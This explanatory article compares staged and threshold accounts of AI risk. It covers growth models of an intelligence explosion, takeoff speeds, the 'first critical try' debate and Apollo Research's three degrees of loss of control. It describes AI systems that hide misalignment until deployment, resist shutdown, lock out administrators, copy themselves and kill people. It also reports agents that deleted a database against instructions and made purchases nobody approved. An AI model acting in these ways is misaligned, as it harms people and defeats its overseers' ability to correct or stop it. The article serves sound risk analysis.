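# Stages or a threshold: classifying AI risk by escalating misalignment

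## What stages and thresholds mean in AI risk

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how the risk increases as well as how large it is. Some think it depends on crossing a single threshold, after which earlier safeguards and evidence no longer apply, so they want to know how near that threshold is. Others think it rises through ordered stages, each marked by a further failure of alignment or human oversight. They want to know which stage today's systems have reached and how people could keep them from reaching the next.

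*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes a case that illustrates the difference. A program learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely. This could be an early step on a path to catastrophe, because the same fault in a far more capable system could do great damage, or it could be no evidence at all about such a system.

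### Misalignment, oversight and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. Bales and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and changes to score higher next time. The boat is a case of reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations met in training. For example, in 2022 Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to gather shields against the monsters, and kept gathering them where there were no monsters.

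The definition of misalignment does not refer to harm, and a misaligned system can be harmless. The boat was harmless partly because human oversight was intact. Human oversight is people's ability to notice what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. People could easily see that the boat was circling and that this was wrong, and a program inside a video game cannot resist being switched off. Bales and colleagues worry more about deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous in use. In that case, people do not notice the problem, so they cannot correct it in time.

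Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe or lasting the loss must be. Misalignment can lead to it, but so could a malfunction in a system with enough access and authority, even if the system has no unwanted aim.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001. Its meaning has never settled. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. Under one of them, the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, while OpenAI's charter requires highly autonomous systems that outperform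 humans at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to exceed the smartest humans in every cognitive skill. Anyone who argues that the danger begins "at AGI" therefore needs to say which definition they mean.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

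### The singularity and its three senses

The best-known name for a decisive point is the singularity. In a memoir of his colleague John von Neumann, who died in 1957, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. To von Neumann, that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman intellect.

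The idea of a superhuman intellect came from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later summaries often drop that condition. He also thought such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

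Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas. His singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Two further claims make his essay a full threshold account. He expected the triggering event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. He also held that confinement would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Vinge thought a threshold could still have visible warning signs, and he listed some, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and the faster spread of ideas. But he denied that anything people learned before the threshold would help them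 after it.

By 2007 the word covered several incompatible theses. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group concerned with AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated three:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves and forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision.
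- **The event horizon.** Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from the present. In its strong form, no one can predict that future at all, since predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Smarter minds can build still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away until it meets physical limits.

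The mild forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends the historical curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a forecast that the event horizon rules out, and assumes a pace that the intelligence explosion would exceed. (Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, although Vinge himself reported von Neumann's earlier use.)

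Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, but his own survey includes an exception. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step need matter no more than earlier rises in complexity. The step could still matter a great deal to people alive at the time. Even so, Chaisson's position is coherent, and a staged account of AI needs the same combination of very large change and no single point at which all earlier knowledge stops applying.

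The phrase "graded singularity framework" describes a family of proposals of this kind rather than one author's theory. A clear example is *Four Phases of AGI*, an online essay that divides the path into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent AGI. The essay treats these phases as blurry bands of varying width, so a fast takeoff is a narrow band between systems that do most human work and systems that could overpower humanity. Within the bands, however, it marks a level of capability at which deploying a misaligned system would be ruinous, and proposes that developers stay below it until safety methods improve. Because this staged account includes a threshold, the two views are less exclusive than their advocates sometimes suppose.

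### Four things a level can measure

Two frameworks can both number their levels from one to five and still measure different things, because a level may record a system's capability, its behaviour, the state of human oversight, or the severity of the harm. The boat had narrow capability and misaligned behaviour, but it was under complete human oversight and caused no harm. A single overall level for the boat would show only one of these four facts.

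The most developed set of levels is for capability. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, rate systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they do that well). Their ratings date from September 2023.

| Level | Entry rule | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | no AI involved | calculator software | human piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
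| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

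A general system reaches a level when it performs at that standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The levels help clarify the dispute over how to define AGI. Morris and colleagues place the view that 2023 chatbots were AGI at Emerging, Legg's definition at Competent, and OpenAI's at Virtuoso.

The rules for placing a system at a level are less precise than the percentiles imply. The DeepMind framework includes no benchmark and deliberately leaves open what share of tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the mapping from percentiles to levels underspecified and notes that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents*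 (2026), they object that the DeepMind framework treats a system as either narrow or general. Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the DeepMind framework, now propose profiling systems across ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They compare systems with a broad sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, whereas the earlier framework used skilled adults, so the same score can yield a different percentile.

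Stages can be defined by numerical thresholds. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) classifies a system as "Self-Improving AI" only if, among other conditions, its measured rate of improvement per unit of resources stays above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Two assessors could apply that rule and agree, but its precision does not establish whether the danger changes on the seventh day.

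Behaviour is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, and give risk-taking and alignment with human values as examples. They leave propensities out of their framework, though they call them critical for decisions about deployment. The capability ladder leaves them out too. Morris and colleagues list misalignment as an example of the risks introduced by fully autonomous AI, which they expect Virtuoso or Superhuman general systems to make possible. The boat was misaligned at a far lower level. This is consistent with their account if they mean misalignment on a dangerous scale, but the ladder has no way to record misalignment on a smaller scale.

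The nearest thing to a scale of oversight in the same framework is its second scale, autonomy, which tracks how much of a task people hand over to AI. It runs from a human who does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues stress that people choose the level of autonomy and may prefer less than a system's abilities would allow. A scale of oversight would also have to record whether people who have handed a task over could still take it back.

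Severity is the measure most familiar from other industries. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers by expected harm and sets in advance the precautions a developer must take at each tier. Expected harm is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely catastrophe and a likely nuisance can fall in the same tier. This approach is well suited to allocating precautions but less suited to showing how misalignment escalates, because wider use can move a system up a tier without any change in its behavior.

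Some scales measure none of the four. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an online essay that builds on remarks by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, ranks possible worlds by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. At level 1, systems do the commonsense version of what people ask without special effort. At level 2, human feedback on the system's answers is enough, and at level 3, AI-generated feedback must be added. Level 4 requires AI help in supervising other AI, level 5 requires AI help in researching better supervision, and level 6 requires tools that inspect a model's internal workings. At level 7, systems routinely defeat all these techniques, though people can still contain the systems and experiment on them. Level 8 requires a theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous.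 Level 9 requires abandoning present methods of building AI, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

A level on this scale describes how hard the alignment problem is, not how badly a system behaves. Nobody yet knows which level is the true one, and new evidence changes only the estimate. The essay does allow for some movement between levels, since more capable systems may need stronger techniques. It put GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3 and suggested that a successor might require level 5. It also assumes a threshold between levels 7 and 8, where a sudden gain in strategic awareness makes earlier alignment techniques obsolete. The researcher Nate Soares calls this a sharp left turn. Because the true level is unknown, so is whether the danger comes in stages or at a threshold. The follow-up essay, *How difficult is AI alignment*, sets out to describe what people should expect to observe at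 different levels, which they would need to know to use the scale before the answer is obvious.

### The three claims of a staged account

A staged account of risk needs more than a numbered list. It makes three claims, and any of them can fail.

First, assessors must be able to tell the levels apart. Each level needs an entry rule, a stated condition for placing a system or event there, and people who apply the rule to the same evidence should mostly agree. The early phases in *Four Phases of AGI* compare a system's abilities with a person's, but the last begins where AI would win a struggle for power against all of humanity, and no one could safely confirm that AI had reached that point.

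The second claim is that the levels come in order, which can mean two things. A higher level may include the lower one by definition, since anyone who outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults also outperforms 90 per cent. Or the lower level may come earlier in time, with an interval in which people can respond. The order in time is the one that matters for safety, and the first kind of order does not guarantee it. A developer could go from a Competent model to a Virtuoso one in a single release, so that no one would ever have worked with an Expert model. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven, and that the ability to learn new skills may speed it up.

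The third claim is that reaching one level raises the chance of the next. Some ladders make this true by definition. If every level 3 event is also a level 2 event, the probability of level 3 given level 2 is the probability of level 3 divided by that of level 2. This is larger than the plain probability of level 3 whenever level 3 is possible and level 2 is uncertain. The increase follows from the definitions and is not evidence about AI. The claim has content only when the entry rules for the two levels describe different things, such as misaligned behaviour at one level and a failure of oversight at the next. Observers could then find a lot of misaligned behaviour and no failures of oversight, which would count against the account.

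Even if minor incidents and later disasters are correlated, the incidents may not cause the disasters. Growing capability might cause both, in which case preventing the incidents would not prevent the disasters. Also, not every risk grows as systems become more capable. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption but to be less likely than lower-level systems to carry out its task incorrectly.

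Most defenders of a threshold can accept the first two claims, that the boat belongs at the lowest stage of a scale of misaligned behaviour and that worse stages lie above it. They disagree with the third. The boat was harmless because people could see what it was doing and switch it off, but a machine able to design its own successors might remove both protections at once.

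## The intelligence explosion as a single threshold

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. His argument also assumes that machines do not become too hard to improve, which could be false. If each doubling of a machine's ability took four times as much research as the one before, progress could keep slowing even if machines designed all their successors.

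The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the missing claim into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster if recalcitrance falls and slower if it rises, in which case it may never amount to an explosion.

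Bostrom thought recalcitrance could well be low near human level, for instance if a single missing insight had been holding back an otherwise finished system. He concluded that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. The formula alone is not enough to establish this, because an observer can work out recalcitrance only after seeing how much progress a given effort produced.

*The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the threshold account more fully. MIRI expects systems with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, because nothing about the human level makes it a natural stopping place. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by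 connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also points to Go, where within a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

These comparisons are good evidence that AI can pass the human level, but weaker evidence that it will do so quickly. Chess programs entered human tournaments in 1967, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until thirty years later. Go also gives a program an exact score after every game, which much of AI research lacks. How quickly AI moves past human level depends on how much research each further improvement needs, and on who or what does that research.

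### A growth model and its threshold

A simple growth model quantifies this. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work developers can get from a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be the total research done on it so far. The model assumes that A = R^r, where the exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling R doubles A, but if r is 0.5, doubling A takes four times the research. The model also assumes that AI does the research at a rate proportional to A, so doubling A doubles the research done each month.

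Under these assumptions, each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the software is twice as good by then, so it does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so the first four take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. These intervals add up to a finite total, so in the model the software reaches infinity after about 58 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress continues forever but keeps slowing. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls by about a fifth at each doubling when r is 1.5 and rises by about a third when r is 0.7.

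| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 174 months | 642 months |
| 0.99 | 1.007 | 12.8 months | 124 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 11.3 months | 116 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.5 months | 52 months |

The threshold at r = 1 is sharp. Just below it, each doubling takes longer than the last, and just above it, the model diverges. But at r = 1.01 the model takes about 146 years to diverge, and for the first decade its curve is almost the same as the curve for r = 0.99. A developer with ten years of ordinary, noisy data could not tell which side of the threshold the research was on.

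Capability also rises smoothly through the threshold. If the return to research, r, rose gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, the doubling time would stop lengthening and begin to shorten, but the software would be only slightly better on the day r passed 1 than the day before. Because r is a property of the research process, r = 1 does not correspond to any particular level of capability. The system in use when r passes 1 might be too weak to threaten anyone, or it might have been dangerous for years, so a threshold in the growth of capability is not necessarily a threshold in danger.

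The infinity is an artefact of the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it depends on treating the feedback loop as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains become. For the curve to reach infinity, the time per cycle must shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never add up to more than two years, whereas the total for cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly treats this delay as a separate variable,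 alongside the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress.

This correction matters less for safety than for mathematics. In the example with r = 1.5, the software has doubled eleven times after about 54 months, and the next doubling would take less than a month. That is probably too short to train a large new model, so the curve stops being credible around that point. But by then the software is already about 2,000 times better than at the start. Ord expects that a strong feedback loop will, by default, produce growth that is faster than exponential but never diverges.

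### Slow and fast takeoff

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. To apply these categories, people have to agree on when a takeoff starts and ends. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. The test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and as fast otherwise.

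Even a "slow" takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. At 3 per cent annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because, before anyone builds an AI that could transform the economy within a year, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so companies would have put it to work.

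Christiano's test does not show whether r is above 1. Suppose world output itself followed the growth model with r = 1.5. The doublings before a 12-month doubling would have taken about 48, 38, 30, 24, 19 and 15 months. The four-year doubling would have ended more than ten years before the one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would count as slow even though output was heading for infinity. The same is true for any value of r. For the takeoff to count as fast, each doubling on a curve of this kind would have to take less than a quarter as long as the one before, and in this model doubling times never shrink by more than half.

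A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore requires a sudden jump in economic growth. This could happen if AI took over research abruptly, or if research accelerated for a long time before it affected the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes how the second could happen. AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve AI software, such as optimising code against a measurable target, without becoming much better at most other work. Economic statistics would then show little change while progress inside a few companies accelerated. If the narrow skills later led to broader ones, the effect on the economy would be sudden. Anyone who relies on a slow takeoff for warning has to assume that companies will sell or use their best systems widely instead of keeping them for research.

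A slow takeoff can also be dangerous. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff and now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These views are compatible because a few years of visible acceleration may not be enough time to solve the problem.

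### The first critical try

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. Part of its case is co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try".

At some point developers will build the first system that could take power from humanity if it tried. If that system is misaligned and its safeguards fail, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Developers can test those safeguards beforehand only on weaker systems, because a test on a system that could take over already carries the full risk. The stronger system will have options that the weaker ones lacked, and it may find flaws that they missed. It may also have behaved well until then only because it had no chance of taking power. So a safeguard's success on weaker systems does not show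 that it will work on this one.

This argument does not depend on r or on a fast takeoff. However gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could take over. The pace affects how much people can learn before then. Suppose a safety team needs six months to retest its methods after each doubling of software. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fourth doubling takes exactly six months and the fifth takes less than five. From about the end of the third year, the software doubles again before the team finishes testing, even though growth is still following the same curve. If r is 1 or less, the team never falls behind. Ord makes the related point that if capability jumps further with each release, society loses the chance to learn from the harmful effects of AIs of intermediate power.

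In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that there will be a first critical try but argued that people can learn useful things before it. Researchers can look for deception in weaker systems and measure which training methods reduce it. They can give a weak system an apparent chance to escape and see whether it tries. They can also use trusted systems to monitor untrusted ones. High-stakes first attempts in other fields have depended on similar rehearsals. Two months before the first Moon landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back.

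Unlike the Moon, however, an AI system might be able to tell a rehearsal from the real event. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would make a good result much less informative. Much of the disagreement is about whether the systems that developers test are working against them. If they are not, a safeguard that has held through many gradual increases in capability will probably hold through one more. But if they are, good behaviour would not distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one that is waiting for an opportunity.

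Yudkowsky's side must assume not only that the critical system is new, but also that at least one fatal problem appears only in that system, or appears earlier in a form that people miss or ignore. This could be likely even if each individual risk is small. If the critical system differs from its predecessors in twenty ways that matter, and each difference independently has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless, the chance that all twenty are harmless is only about 36 per cent. But the risks may not be independent. If most of them depend on one underlying fact, such as whether the system seeks power at all, the chance that all twenty are harmless could be close to 95 per cent. Nobody has shown which of these cases is closer to the truth.

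Christiano's side must assume that developers will have enough time between one system and the next to learn from each, that they will act on what they learn even when a competitor is close behind, and that tests can distinguish a safe system from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. The first assumption depends most directly on the strength of the feedback loop, which people began trying to measure in 2026.

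### The strength of the feedback in 2026

In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading AI developers said that the singularity had arrived, meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition is so broad that an AI that made researchers one per cent faster would meet it, whatever the value of r. The report of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the use of AI in research as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

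Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, set a stricter condition. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their main model it would if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the r of the growth model. The simple model assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research, which in effect sets the other two factors to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate these factors instead. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

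The estimate for r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year. The last factor is about 6.5 on the index's scale. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

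The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three factors a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. They add that it is probably getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

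Their conclusion is tentative, and other figures from their own survey of the evidence would change it. The threefold figure for algorithms covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One later estimate, for the whole development process, is tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7 per cent a point, so the condition would already hold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent a point. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The data do not settle whether the product is above or below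 1, although most of the known errors in the fourfold figure make a value below 1 more likely.

The calculation also leaves out slower loops, in which more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips. Including them would make acceleration easier. Acceleration could be harder, however, if AI speeds up only the parts of the work that are easy to check. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall once the remaining parts became bottlenecks.

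GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a second paper, published two weeks later, on 28 September. The paper's authors include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would then help to build better successors. The authors cite two company reports as signs of movement in this direction. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision in August 2026, and OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days.

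The two papers seem to disagree because they define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean that years of progress happen in months or less, which is possible even when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7, so the feedback gradually dies away, and automation makes research ten times faster on the day it begins. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the first five take about a year instead of nearly ten. Progress slows afterwards, but people would have had about a year to deal with software 32 times better than before. A single large jump in research effort could therefore be as dangerous as a loop that sustains itself.

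That jump is far from certain. Millions of AI researchers would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, cites Axios as saying that the authors accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating all research and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. It also notes that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity.

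Chan and colleagues fear that people may have little or no oversight of automated research, so that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control. They also expect that a small lead in AI could become decisive, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict. Their proposals include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and emergency plans for a loss of control. These measures make sense only if people can see the danger coming and slow it down, which Vinge doubted. A speed limit is meant to turn a sudden transition into a series of steps, with time to test at each one.

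To enforce any of this, governments would need to know how strong the feedback is. Chan and colleagues want auditors inside the leading companies, and reports from those companies on how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of the same information. They found no public data on one of the most important quantities, the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers.

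## Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

An emergency plan for a loss of control has to specify which events would trigger it, but the leading definitions differ on what counts. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, covers only systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This could be a loss of control under the code's wording, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it was not one under the report's, because regaining control was easy.

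*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single threshold with three degrees of loss of control. It comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people and pursue misaligned goals. Stix and colleagues started from the events that researchers describe when they warn of a loss of control, and asked how bad those events would be and how hard they would be to stop.

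### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, and applied three filters. A passage had to explain in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome, and that outcome had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the two above. Forty scenarios passed these two filters. The third required enough detail to estimate what the outcome would cost, and 12 scenarios passed it.

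Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which requires stopping both the AI system from doing anything more and the harmful process it has already started. Persistence differs from permanence. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. If the wiped database had no backup, the loss was permanent, but its persistence was still low because there was no ongoing harm to stop.

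Both axes use money as their measure. The Playbook converts a scenario's estimated cost into a score on a logarithmic scale, where $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. Ten extra points mean a cost about 30 times higher. The top of the scale is close to the estimate for human extinction, $543.5 trillion. That figure is the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each human life at $50,000.

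### The three degrees and their boundaries

**Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. Its upper boundary is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which Stix and colleagues got by adjusting a 2011 figure for inflation. That year, a US government assessment of national threats treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. None of the 12 scenarios falls below the boundary, so their examples of Deviation are real cases. One is the wiped database. In the other, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without asking him.

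**Bounded Loss of Control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, CyberChain Reaction, organisations across the United States adopt an AI system for cybersecurity. In 2028 it starts to treat human delays as a risk, locks out administrators and responds to shutdown attempts as attacks. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery takes a long time because the AI has embedded itself in firmware and backups. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues scaled up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole country.

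**Strict Loss of Control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. Its lower boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The other four scenarios fall into this category. In one of them, from the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI system comes to see people as an obstacle and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

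| Event | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | $31 | 10 | Deviation |
| AI system copies itself and robs financial institutions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| AI email assistant makes many people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems cause three months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| CyberChain Reaction | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
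| AI-made pandemic kills 25 to 35 per cent of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

(The scores follow from the Playbook's formula. The eggs were not among the 12 scenarios.)

Stix and colleagues say that none of these boundaries is exact. The estimates are rough too, but because the scale is logarithmic, the imprecision often doesn't change a scenario's degree. For example, the estimate for CyberChain Reaction runs from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, and the scenario is Bounded at either end.

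Near the lower boundary, a single assumption can determine a scenario's degree. In the email scenario, an AI writing assistant gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful, and years pass before everyone notices. Stix and colleagues assumed it would raise the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder by one percentage point. If they had assumed a fifth of a point, the yearly cost would have been about $1.3 billion and the scenario would have been a Deviation. The degree also depends on where the boundary is set. The same government assessment used a lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI-driven attack on a power station that cost $500 million would therefore be a national-level event for the US government but only a Deviation in the Playbook.

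The upper end of the middle degree is almost 400,000 times its lower end, so the degree includes both an outbreak of anxiety and the deaths of more than two billion people. A situation could worsen from one to the other without changing degree. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide this degree further.

Apollo Research also concludes that Deviation is not really loss of control, and after the first chapter it uses the term only for the other two degrees. One of its reasons is that none of the 12 scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion. This is weak evidence of where control ends, because people write such scenarios to warn of disasters. Its better reason is that the EU code lists loss of control among systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market, and a Deviation such as an unwanted purchase of eggs does not have one.

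### Two axes and one order

Events can be ranked in a single order by severity and persistence only if the more severe events are also more persistent. The Playbook's graph cannot show whether they are, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal.

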